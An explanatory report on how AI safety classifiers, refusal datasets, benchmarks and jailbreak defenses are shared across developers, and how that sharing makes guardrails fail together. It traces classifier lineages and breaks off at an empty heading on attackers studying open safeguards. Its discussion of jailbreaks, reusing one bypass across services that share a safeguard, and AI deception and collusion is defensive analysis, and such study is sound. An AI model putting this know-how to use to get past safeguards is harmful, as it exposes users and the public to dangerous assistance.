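# Shared AI safety classifiers, training data and benchmarks as a source of common failure

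## The safety tools that AI developers share, and what failing together means

Companies that offer chatbots and other products built on large AI models put safeguards around those models to keep users from getting help with weapons or crimes. Many download safety classifiers that other firms have released, train on public collections of harmful requests, copy published defenses and measure the result on public tests. Sharing saves work and lets outsiders compare products, but a flaw in one popular part can turn up in many otherwise different products.

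AI developers share four kinds of tools: safety classifiers, refusal-training datasets, safety benchmarks and jailbreak defenses. Following one harmful request from when a user types it to when the model answers shows what each tool does.

### One request and the safeguards in its way

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Part of the protection comes from refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer trained the model on a refusal-training dataset, which pairs harmful requests with the refusals the developer wants. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists this among the common methods of refusal training. But a model that refuses a plain request may comply when the user rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context. An input that gets past safety training in this way is called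 a jailbreak.

Before release, the developer also tested the model on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts and a matching set of harmless ones. A grader, usually another AI model, classifies each response as harmful or not, and the share of attempts that produce a harmful response is the attack success rate. The harmless prompts test for false refusals, where a safeguard blocks a request it should have allowed. Benchmark scores can mislead because test items sometimes leak into training data (contamination), and a good score may then reflect little more than memorization. Graders are also inconsistent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, gave the same grader the same prompt twice and got different verdicts in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs.

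A user's request passes through a guardrail stack, the set of safeguards around the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled a stack of seven safeguards, and its order is a reasonable guide to how such stacks work. Filters that need little compute come first and reject text that looks statistically odd. Two small detectors then check the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request. The next safeguard is a safety classifier, or guard model, which is a separate model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Each has its own lineage, meaning its base model, training data and source of labels. The jailbreak defenses come last. These are methods that a developer adds around the model to make jailbreaks fail. One defense in this stack places a fixed reminder to refuse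 in front of the user's prompt. Another runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. If the model still answers, the safety classifier checks the answer before the user sees it.

The request succeeds only if every stage lets it through. The benchmark is not one of these stages, so a flaw in it does harm indirectly, by making a weak safeguard look strong so that developers deploy it. A gap in a refusal-training dataset can give every model trained on that dataset the same blind spot, a kind of input that a safeguard regularly misjudges.

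Developers stack safeguards to limit the damage when any one fails, a strategy usually called defence-in-depth (International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update*, 2025). Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the safeguards always fail at the same time, in which case nine of them add no protection. How much protection a real stack gives depends on where it lies between those two figures.

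### Two reasons why safeguards fail together

Safety engineers have long had terms for this kind of failure. The entry *common mode failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the standard electrotechnical dictionary, covers components that fail "in the same manner or mode due to a single event or cause". The IADC Lexicon's *Common Mode Failures* reproduces an ISO definition that allows the causes to differ, and engineers often say "common cause" when they want to specify a single cause. Because the concern with shared AI safeguards is a single cause, common-mode failure here means the failure of several components or systems from one shared cause. Correlated failure is a broader term for failures that coincide more often than independent failures would, whatever the reason.

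The obvious reason systems fail together is that they share a part. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that running identical copies of a program gives no sure protection against design faults, because each copy has the same faults. Any input that triggers a fault will make every copy that receives it fail. The shared part need not be visible in the finished product. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, name training data as the most obvious concern for AI, since two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations.

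But safeguards with nothing in common can fail together too, because some requests are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for software that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on input x. Two independently developed versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a double failure is the square of the average θ, the value expected if failures were independent, plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which never happens in practice.

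Programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In a small invented example, Littlewood and colleagues take a program whose inputs are trivial 99% of the time and difficult otherwise. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found a similar pattern in real programs in the 1980s. They collected 27 separately written versions of one program, ran a million test cases, and found simultaneous failures far more often than independence allows. Yet when they grouped the versions in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, a large improvement but much smaller than independence would predict.

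AI safeguards seem to face the same problem. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on language models from 2023, the harmful behavior the attacker sought explained 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, before accounting for which defense was used.

### The chance that two safeguards both fail

For two safeguards that face the same input there is an exact formula. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probability that each fails on a harmful request drawn at random, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent. Then:

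joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the probability that both fail if the failures are independent. The remaining term is the covariance of the two failures, which is ρ times the product of their standard deviations (the square root). It is the amount that failing together adds to the independent case.

Take two safeguards that each miss one harmful request in ten, so that p₁ = p₂ = 0.1 and the root equals 0.09.

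| Correlation ρ | Both safeguards miss a harmful request | What the second safeguard adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | cuts misses from 10% to 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | cuts misses from 10% to 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | nothing |

The middle row is plausible. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions by AI agents, and that both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases. If their failures were independent, that figure would be 1.1%. At a correlation of 0.5, a second safeguard provides half the benefit it would if failures were independent.

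False refusals, by contrast, are less common when filters make the same mistakes. If either of two filters can block a request and each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests, together they block 19% of them if their mistakes are independent, but only 10% if their mistakes coincide. A developer who succeeds in making safeguards err differently will therefore refuse more harmless requests, which annoys customers.

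The formula has several limits. The correlation, ρ, can reach 1 only when both safeguards fail equally often. If one fails on 5% of requests and the other on 20%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.46, even when the worse safeguard misses everything the better one misses, so a modest correlation may hide complete overlap. The formula also assumes that both safeguards receive the same text, but real stacks run in sequence, and a jailbreak defense that alters the prompt changes what the later stages have to judge. The most important limit is that the formula describes requests drawn at random from a fixed collection, and attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that two defenses failing on the same prompt is different from an attacker beating each defense with a prompt made for it. Neither is enough to determine what the attacker can do against the full stack.

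ρ also doesn't show why the safeguards fail together. Suppose two safeguards have no common ancestry. Four requests in five are easy, and neither safeguard ever misses them. Each misses half of the remaining fifth, independently of the other. Each safeguard then fails on 10% of all requests, and both fail on 5%. Now suppose instead that the two safeguards contain the same classifier, which has a blind spot covering 4.7% of requests, and that each fails independently on about 5.6% of the other requests. The failure rates are again 10% each and 5% jointly, and the correlation is about 0.44 in both cases. In the second case, replacing the shared classifier in one safeguard would help a lot. In the first, there is no shared part to replace, so the developer would need a safeguard for which different requests are hard.

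### One stack and many services

All of this concerns several safeguards around one model. People often confuse it with many services, each with its own model and customers, relying on the same safeguard. With several safeguards around one model, harm occurs only if they all fail, so correlation between their failures raises the expected amount of harm. But each failure does harm by itself when it happens in a separate service, and correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures across those services.

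If someone sends the same harmful request to 100 services, each of which lets through 5% of harmful requests, the expected number of failures is five whether or not the services share a safeguard. Sharing one does change how the failures are distributed.

| | 100 safeguards that fail independently | One safeguard in all 100 services |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one service fails | 99.4% | 5% |
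| Chance that more than ten fail | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | about 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 5% |

With independent safeguards, a handful of services fail on almost every request. With a shared one, nothing happens nineteen times out of twenty, and on the twentieth request everything fails at once. (The shared column assumes that the safeguard alone decides the outcome. Differences between the models behind it would soften the contrast.)

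Often this makes no practical difference. If the failures are accidents that nobody goes looking for, and each does its own small damage, a thousand such requests produce about 5,000 failures and the same total harm either way. Sharing can even be safer when one leak of a piece of information is as bad as a hundred. The relevant row is then the chance that at least one service fails, which is much lower with a shared safeguard, provided that the safeguard is no weaker than the ones it replaces and that the attacker gives up after one attempt.

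The difference matters mainly because most attackers do not give up. Someone who keeps trying will sooner or later find a request in the 5% that a safeguard misses, and can then reuse it. That request will work on all 100 services if they share the safeguard, but on only about five of the other 99 if their safeguards fail independently. Security researchers call it transfer when an attack succeeds against a model it was not made for. A group of systems that depend on the same component, or on near copies of it, is a monoculture, and its weakness is that attacks transfer between the systems with almost no extra effort.

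Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that breaks a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. For breaking all of a group of 100 services, the value is 0.01 if one attack is enough and 1 if each service needs a separate attack. To see how the measure behaves, they took 20 varied image classifiers that recognize handwritten digits and trained them further on the labels of a single teacher model, a form of training called distillation. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the group fell substantially, while the success rate against individual models hardly changed. A developer who tested only one of the 20 would therefore have missed the problem, although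 results from digit classifiers may not carry over to chatbots.

Sharing also matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose the damage rises with the square of the number of services that fail together. The expected damage is then about 30 units with independent safeguards and 500 with a shared one, although the average number of failures is still five. Slower repair is a realistic cause of this kind of growth. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* models computer networks in which machines that fail together take longer to repair, which raises the expected loss. Even a risk-neutral firm therefore has a reason to vary its software, whereas in the textbook case spreading risk leaves the expected loss unchanged and appeals only to the risk-averse.

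Shared classifiers can also affect users with harmless requests. A researcher whom one service wrongly refuses can try another, but this may not help if both run the same classifier. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls it systemic failure when every system fails the same person, and divides the observed rate of such cases by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two services each wrongly refuse 10% of harmless requests, and their wrong refusals have a correlation of 0.5, that ratio is 5.5.

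Improving a shared tool does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when decision-makers such as employers all adopt the same algorithm, their collective decisions can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. The theorem is a warning for AI safeguards only by analogy, because the employers choose among the same applicants, whereas safety classifiers do not compete for requests.

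People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Critics of monoculture think that shared safeguards spread the same blind spots, so an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in many services. Defenders of common tools reply that a good shared classifier or benchmark protects developers who could not have built one, and lets outsiders check everybody's safeguards by the same standard. Others doubt that using different tools changes much, because separately built safeguards still learn from similar data and fail on the same hard requests. Another reason for doubt is that, according to earlier work cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

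## Where open safety classifiers get their models, data and tests

To build a safety classifier, developers usually start with an existing language model. They collect prompts and responses, have people or another model label them safe or unsafe, and fine-tune the language model, which means training it further, on the labeled examples. They then report its scores on a handful of tests. Two classifiers with different names can therefore be built from the same model and much of the same data, and scored on the same tests.

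### The same prompts behind five developers' classifiers

The most common component is HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. It contains conversations between paid workers and Anthropic's language models, many of which the workers steered toward harmful topics. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 safety classifiers and listed HH-RLHF as training data for six of them: four early Llama Guard models and two sizes of ShieldGemma. The developers' papers and model cards confirm this and indicate that several classifiers missing from the list also derive from HH-RLHF.

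Every prompt in the training data for Meta's first Llama Guard came from Anthropic. Meta kept only the opening message of each Anthropic conversation, and one of its models wrote new responses, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's red team (staff who attack its models to find weaknesses) then labelled each prompt-response pair, and the company trained the classifier on about 10,500 of the 13,997 pairs (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Meta started from the same training set for Llama Guard 2, with labels for a new list of harm categories, according to the model card reproduced on Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* page. The English data for Llama Guard 3 has the same origin, according to the card in Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* catalogue entry.

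Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on the training data for Llama Guard 3 and for a version of Llama Guard 3 that reads images, plus some additions, according to the description that NVIDIA hosts. The data therefore probably still includes Anthropic's prompts, although the description does not name them and Wu and colleagues list only in-house data for the model.

Google made less use of HH-RLHF's prompts. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a pool of 14,000 examples from HH-RLHF and 120,000 written by language models. Google cut the pool to 15,000, favoring examples that were hard for an earlier Gemma model to classify, and trained on 10,500 of them.

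The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, used Anthropic's prompts to train its classifier WildGuard. This is easy to miss because Wu and colleagues name only Ai2's own dataset. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *WildGuard* that 9,491 of their 86,759 training items came from older collections written by human annotators, including HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-teaming data. They say these collections include the prompts used to build the training set for Aegis Guard, an NVIDIA classifier. NVIDIA also fine-tuned Aegis Guard from Llama Guard, which gives it a second link to Anthropic's prompts.

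IBM is the fifth developer. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) paired 7,000 HH-RLHF prompts with new responses. They later added 1,000 examples that were difficult for an early version of their classifier.

Other classifiers reuse data from these. PolyGuard, from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, was trained partly on machine translations of WildGuard's data. GuardReasoner, released by Yue Liu and colleagues in 2025, was trained on public datasets, including WildGuard's, with written reasoning added by GPT-4o. The table also includes the classifiers that serve as graders for HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and are released with it.

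| Classifier | Base model | Training data | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (Meta, 2023) | Llama 2 | Anthropic prompts with new responses | Meta's red team |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta, 2024) | Llama 3 | Llama Guard 1's training set, plus harder variants | New labels; labeler not stated |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta, 2024) | Llama 3.1 or 3.2 | Llama Guard 1's English data, plus human and synthetic data | Not stated |
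| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | Llama Guard 3's data, plus additions | Not stated |
| Aegis Guard (NVIDIA, 2024) | Llama Guard 1 | About 26,000 exchanges between people and models | Human annotators |
| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Gemma 2 | 10,500 examples, mainly synthetic | Three human raters per example |
| WildGuard (Ai2, 2024) | Mistral 7B | 86,759 items, mainly synthetic | Mainly GPT-4; OpenAI's Moderation API for real users' prompts |
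| HarmBench classifiers (2024) | Llama 2 and Mistral | Unpublished | GPT-4 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM, 2024) | Granite 3.0 | Anthropic prompts with new responses, plus synthetic data | Three human annotators for about 10,000 pairs |
| GuardReasoner (2025) | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Public training sets, including WildGuard's | Existing labels, with reasoning from GPT-4o |
| PolyGuard (2025) | Qwen 2.5 | 1.91 million pairs in 17 languages | Partly WildGuard's labels |
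| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (NVIDIA, 2025) | Llama 3.1 | 514,617 synthetic examples | NVIDIA's automated pipeline |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | Qwen 3 | 1.19 million in-house examples | Votes among Qwen models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | gpt-oss | In-house | In-house |

Most of these developers borrowed Anthropic's prompts and then collected their own responses and labels, so a mistake by Meta's red team did not pass to Granite Guardian. But the classifiers share the same range of requests. If Anthropic's workers seldom thought of a certain kind of request in 2022, it is likely to be rare in every dataset derived from their conversations.

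The dependence has also weakened over time. Anthropic supplied all the prompts for the first Llama Guard, but only about a tenth of ShieldGemma's initial pool. All older human-written collections together make up about a tenth of WildGuard's training set. But when Rao and colleagues left the older human-written prompts out of WildGuard's training in 2024, its average score for spotting harmful responses on public tests fell from 82.4 to 76.4.

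### Base models, labels and in-house data

Many open safety classifiers are built on models from the same two companies. Of the 18 classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested, eight started from Alibaba's Qwen models and six from Meta's Llama models. Even competitors can use the same base. NVIDIA built both *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* and its earlier NemoGuard on Meta's Llama 3.1. *Aegis2.0* (2025) compares another classifier built on Llama 3.1 with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and notes that the two have the same starting point.

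Changing the base model may not change a classifier much, however. Rao and colleagues tried several base models for WildGuard and found only small differences in accuracy, which they took as a sign that the training data mattered most. The versions may still have made different mistakes, but the result is a reason to compare classifiers' data and labels before counting how many base models they use.

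Several open classifiers also depend on labels from GPT-4. WildGuard's developers used it at nearly every stage. It wrote harmless prompts that look dangerous, labelled much of the training data, flagged doubtful items in the test set and judged whether jailbreaks had succeeded. Rao and colleagues checked 500 of its labels against human votes and found that they matched on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses, which are harder to label. Some of the differences are probably matters of opinion, since the human annotators also disagreed with one another. But any consistent error in GPT-4's labels could reach WildGuard, and then PolyGuard and GuardReasoner through WildGuard's data.

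The best evidence against heavy sharing comes from newer classifiers. Wu and colleagues list only in-house data for five of their 18 entries: Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and three sizes of Qwen3Guard. The Llama Guard 4 entry is doubtful for the reason given above. Qwen3Guard is stronger evidence because its 1.19 million examples are far too many for Anthropic's prompts to dominate.

In-house data can still come from a narrow source. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used Qwen models to produce unsafe responses, label examples by vote, correct the labels and translate the data into 15 more languages. It then trained a Qwen model on the data. Checked against a small human-labelled set, the labels had an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right). Using its own models made Alibaba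 less dependent on other companies' data, but a misjudgment common to Qwen models could survive every step. If a service runs a Qwen chatbot behind Qwen3Guard, the chatbot's own safety training and the classifier both come from Qwen models, so they may miss the same harmful content.

Developers also disagree about what counts as harmful, which makes their classifiers less alike. Google trained ShieldGemma on six kinds of harm. Alibaba's list includes copyright violations and politically sensitive misinformation, and it adds a "controversial" label for cases on which reasonable policies differ. Meta, by contrast, has based its categories since Llama Guard 2 on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and hopes that others will adopt the same standard. Common categories make classifiers easier to compare, but a harm missing from the list may go unlabelled in many training sets.

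### Shared tests

Even developers who collect their own training data tend to report results on the same public tests. Alibaba's team writes that its English evaluation of Qwen3Guard "generally" follows WildGuard's settings, and the two evaluations use almost all the same tests. The next table shows which developers reported results on which tests.

| Test | What it contains | Classifiers with reported results |
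|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 passages of web text | Llama Guard 1 and 2, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard |
| ToxicChat | About 10,000 exchanges between real users and chatbots | Llama Guard 1, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard |
| XSTest | Prompts that test for false refusals | Llama Guard 2 and 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard |
| BeaverTails | Questions and answers labelled for harm | Llama Guard 2, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard |
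| HarmBench, SafeRLHF, SimpleSafetyTests, Aegis and WildGuardTest | Harmful requests or responses, some with harmless ones mixed in | WildGuard, Qwen3Guard |
| Developers' internal sets | Examples labelled under each developer's own policy | Llama Guard 1 to 4, ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard |

The most widely used test here, the OpenAI Moderation set, is an odd fit for chatbots. Google's team points out that it comes from a web crawl and resembles neither users' prompts nor models' answers. It probably remains popular because earlier papers used it, which lets readers compare a new classifier's scores with older ones.

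Developers reuse published scores as well as test items. Google took its competitors' results on the two public tests from earlier papers. In the Qwen3Guard report, WildGuard's scores on 11 English tests match those in WildGuard's own paper to the decimal. Reusing scores saves work and keeps comparisons consistent, but a mistake in the original measurement would carry over into later papers.

Test sets and training sets can also come from the same source. Meta found that Llama Guard 2's training set overlapped with the BeaverTails test set because both used prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It made new splits of BeaverTails to keep the test items out of training. Any classifier trained on Anthropic's prompts and tested on BeaverTails, including WildGuard, has the same risk of overlap.

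XSTest sorts its harmless prompts into ten types, such as prompts containing words with a violent second meaning. Ai2 and IBM both asked language models to write new training prompts of these types, and IBM adapted its instructions from WildGuard's. Their classifiers could therefore train on the kinds of prompts XSTest uses without seeing any of its test items. Similarly, the unsafe prompts in *TRACE* come from S-Eval, a public collection that Alibaba also used to train Octopus, one of the classifiers tested.

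### How many services use these classifiers

Public figures show that open classifiers are easy to get, but give much less information about how many products depend on them. The clearest example of a default classifier is Meta's Llama Guard 3. According to its model card, Meta recommends deploying it with Llama 3.1 models and includes it by default in the reference implementations, which are sample systems that developers can copy. Developers who start from these samples get Llama Guard without having to choose it.

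Cloud companies make it easy to add Llama Guard to an existing AI system. Microsoft lists Llama Guard 3 in its model catalogue, and Cloudflare offers it as a hosted service under the name *llama-guard-3-8b*. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, includes Llama Guard in a software library for running safety classifiers. None of these listings shows how many customers use the model.

One hosting company, Replicate, reports 76,900 runs of Llama Guard 4 on its *llama-guard-4-12b* page. A service that checked a million messages a day would reach that count in less than two hours. The runs could come from one small product, from many developers trying out the classifier, or from researchers running benchmarks.

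Download counts have similar problems. A company may download a classifier once and screen millions of conversations with it, or download it every time an automated test starts and never put it in a product. A model's count also excludes downloads of copies posted separately. The Hugging Face page that reproduces Meta's card for Llama Guard 2 belongs to a third party that converted the model into smaller files, and its 315 downloads in a month do not include downloads of Meta's original. Such copies may behave much like the original. When Meta compressed Llama Guard 3, its F1 score on English responses fell from 0.939 to 0.936.

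A download also doesn't show how a developer uses the classifier. Some developers may block every message it flags, while others may only record the flags or fine-tune the classifier to behave differently. A classifier can also influence a chatbot during training. Alibaba used Qwen3Guard's judgments as a training signal to make another model safer. A model trained this way could take on some of the classifier's blind spots, even if no classifier runs when customers use it.

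Counting the models and datasets known to derive from a training dataset is more informative than counting its downloads. Anthropic's prompts ended up in the training data of classifiers from at least five developers, and Rao and colleagues also trace them into Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a refusal-training dataset. The same prompts can therefore shape both a chatbot's refusals and the classifier meant to catch what those refusals miss.

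To judge how far one flaw could spread, one would need to know what share of services run each classifier, weighted by their number of users, and how many of those services let the classifier make the final decision. Hosting pages and download counts don't provide either figure.

### Classifiers that the large laboratories build for themselves

The companies behind the most capable models can afford their own safeguards. OpenAI has an internal classifier called Safety Reasoner, which it tested alongside its open gpt-oss-safeguard models in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. In one test, OpenAI gave each model several written policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Safety Reasoner and the gpt-oss-safeguard models all did better than gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025.

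Whoever runs the open version, gpt-oss-safeguard, supplies its policy, so two services can use the same model and block different things. But if the model misreads what a user wants because the request is disguised, rewriting the policy may not help either service.

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic prompts and responses, which language models generate from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. When the rules change, the company can generate new training data instead of waiting for annotators. Google has published how it made ShieldGemma, but it may protect its Gemini chatbot in other ways.

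This limits how many products a flaw in an open classifier can affect. A blind spot in Llama Guard does not by itself expose ChatGPT or Claude if OpenAI and Anthropic rely on their own classifiers. The most exposed firms build products on open models and lack the staff or data to train a classifier.

Open classifiers are only partly separate from the large laboratories, because much of their training data comes from them. Anthropic's workers wrote many of the prompts, Google's Gemini generated much of ShieldGemma's data, and OpenAI's models labelled much of WildGuard's. If OpenAI's internal classifiers misclassify some of the same requests as GPT-4, an open classifier that was trained on GPT-4's labels could miss those requests too, even though it shares no components with OpenAI's classifiers.

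## The case that shared safeguards spread the same blind spots

Critics of monoculture worry less about how good a safeguard is than about how many services depend on it. For Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the danger comes from "all members in the population sharing the same weakness", even if no member is especially weak. Dan Geer and other security researchers made the same case about computer networks in 2003. Applied to AI safeguards, the argument has four premises:

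1. Developers reuse safeguards, because a ready-made one costs much less than a new one.
2. Reuse copies errors. Safeguards made from the same model, data or labels tend to misjudge the same requests.
3. Attackers can study an open safeguard on their own computers for as long as they like, then use what they find against every service that relies on it.
4. Each developer gains by choosing the best tool available, while the public bears the risk that many services fail together.

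If all four are true, a group of services can be much easier to break than tests of any single service suggest.

### Premise 1: developers reuse safeguards

Companies reuse classifiers mainly to save money. Fortune (2025) reported that companies could train their own, but that this was slow and potentially expensive because they had to collect examples of forbidden content, then collect more and retrain whenever their policy changed. Classifier makers also save money by reusing data, which is why the training data of five developers includes Anthropic's prompts.

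Reuse would matter less if developers could easily switch classifiers. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes a Mozilla.ai software library that runs many safety classifiers through one interface, so a developer can compare them and replace one with another. But easy switching also lets everyone move to whichever classifier scores best, and many of the alternatives have common origins. The evidence that safeguards are shared is good on how developers build classifiers but poor on how many services run each one.

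### Premise 2: reuse copies errors

The simplest case is one classifier fine-tuned from another. NVIDIA made Aegis Guard from Llama Guard, and *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that the two behave very similarly, though it bases this on a few example outputs.

Classifiers can also inherit a blind spot from shared data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a rare group of qualified applicants who are missing by chance from a training set. Every model trained on that set may reject them, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The same reasoning applies to harmful requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is of a certain kind, and a training set contains 1,000 requests drawn at random. The chance that the set contains none of that kind is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If three developers share the set, all three lack examples of that kind about 37% of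 the time, compared with about 5% if each draws its own set.

Retraining on the same data can't supply the missing examples, but it can help when a model errs because of chance events in training, such as its random starting point. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some learning methods, the probability that every retrained version makes the same such mistake falls exponentially with the number of versions.

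In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data. They trained models on German credit records and US census records to predict several things about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one condition, all the models learned from the same records. In the other, each model had its own sample of the same size from the same source. The researchers repeated this with four types of model and averaged the results over 25 runs.

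Sharing records generally made it more common for every model to fail the same person, but each model's error rate barely changed, so someone who tested the models one at a time would not have noticed the difference. In some settings, the effect disappeared or reversed.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. The team trained some classifiers of celebrity photographs from scratch and built others on CLIP, a model already trained on a huge collection of captioned images. The classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often, the opposite of what the team expected. They suspect that CLIP's broader training kept those built on it from learning quirks of the photographs. These models date from 2022 or earlier and none was a safety classifier, but the results suggest that critics should worry more about shared training data than about shared base models.

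Tests of actual safety classifiers provide a better objection, since Wu and colleagues found that related classifiers can err in opposite directions. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models had a much higher rate of false alarms than of missed harmful content, while Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard showed the reverse. Meta built Llama Guard 2 from the training set of Llama Guard 1, so shared data did not give the two the same overall pattern of mistakes.

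Critics can answer that these rates partly reflect how readily a classifier flags content in general. A cautious classifier and a permissive one may still do worst on the same requests. To settle this, researchers would have to check, request by request, how often related classifiers miss the same harmful content and whether unrelated ones do so less often.

### Commercial systems that fail the same people

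*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of case-by-case comparison for nine other commercial AI systems, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three of the systems recognized spoken commands, three read emotions from faces and three judged whether a text was positive. The study used their answers from 2020 to 2022 on 11 datasets. On every dataset, the three systems for that task were all wrong on the same input more often than they would have been if their errors had been independent.

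| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial emotion (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Updates did little to fix the errors that all three companies' systems shared. When a company improved its system, these shared errors made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 shared errors in the WAIMAI data and made 78 new ones. If safety classifiers improve in the same way, new versions will mostly learn to catch what at least one other classifier already catches.

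The study doesn't show that shared parts caused the joint failures. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team knew nothing about the data or models behind the commercial systems. Some of the joint failures may have occurred because the cases were hard. In a separate test on images of skin lesions, two dermatologists erred together even more than two AI models did. On the images that both doctors got right, the models' joint errors were about as common as they would be if the models erred independently. But difficulty doesn't explain every joint failure, because all three emotion-reading systems failed on some faces that human labelers found easy.

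*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which reports on language models trading in simulated financial markets, challenges this premise more directly. Whether two models came from the same company did not predict how closely their failures matched, and two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weaker models from the same company. This is evidence against buying from several companies as a remedy. But a company's name is only a rough guide to what its models have in common, so the result provides little evidence about two classifiers trained on the same labels.

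### Safety methods that rest on the same assumptions

Safeguards can also share weaknesses without sharing any data or code, if they depend on the same assumption. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and asked which of seven conditions might cause each to fail. The conditions are:

- a cost that developers are unwilling to pay
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- deception that emerges early in training
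- collusion between AI systems
- narrow training on bad behavior that makes a model misbehave widely
- tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform
- safety training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People reward a model's better answers | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | A model gives the rewards, following written rules | 6 |
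| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter how a model represents concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People divide tasks among weaker models and train the next model on the combined result | 2 |

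The first three techniques are easy to add to current training methods, but all three could fail under five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one of these failure conditions, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

Dung and Mai reasoned from the literature rather than running an experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table treats iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion problems, but their text suggests that it may be prone to both. The analysis also doesn't show how often two techniques that share a weakness would fail together. Because it covers ways of training models and leaves out monitoring, it is more relevant to refusal training than to safety classifiers.

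### Premise 3: attackers can study an open safeguard in private

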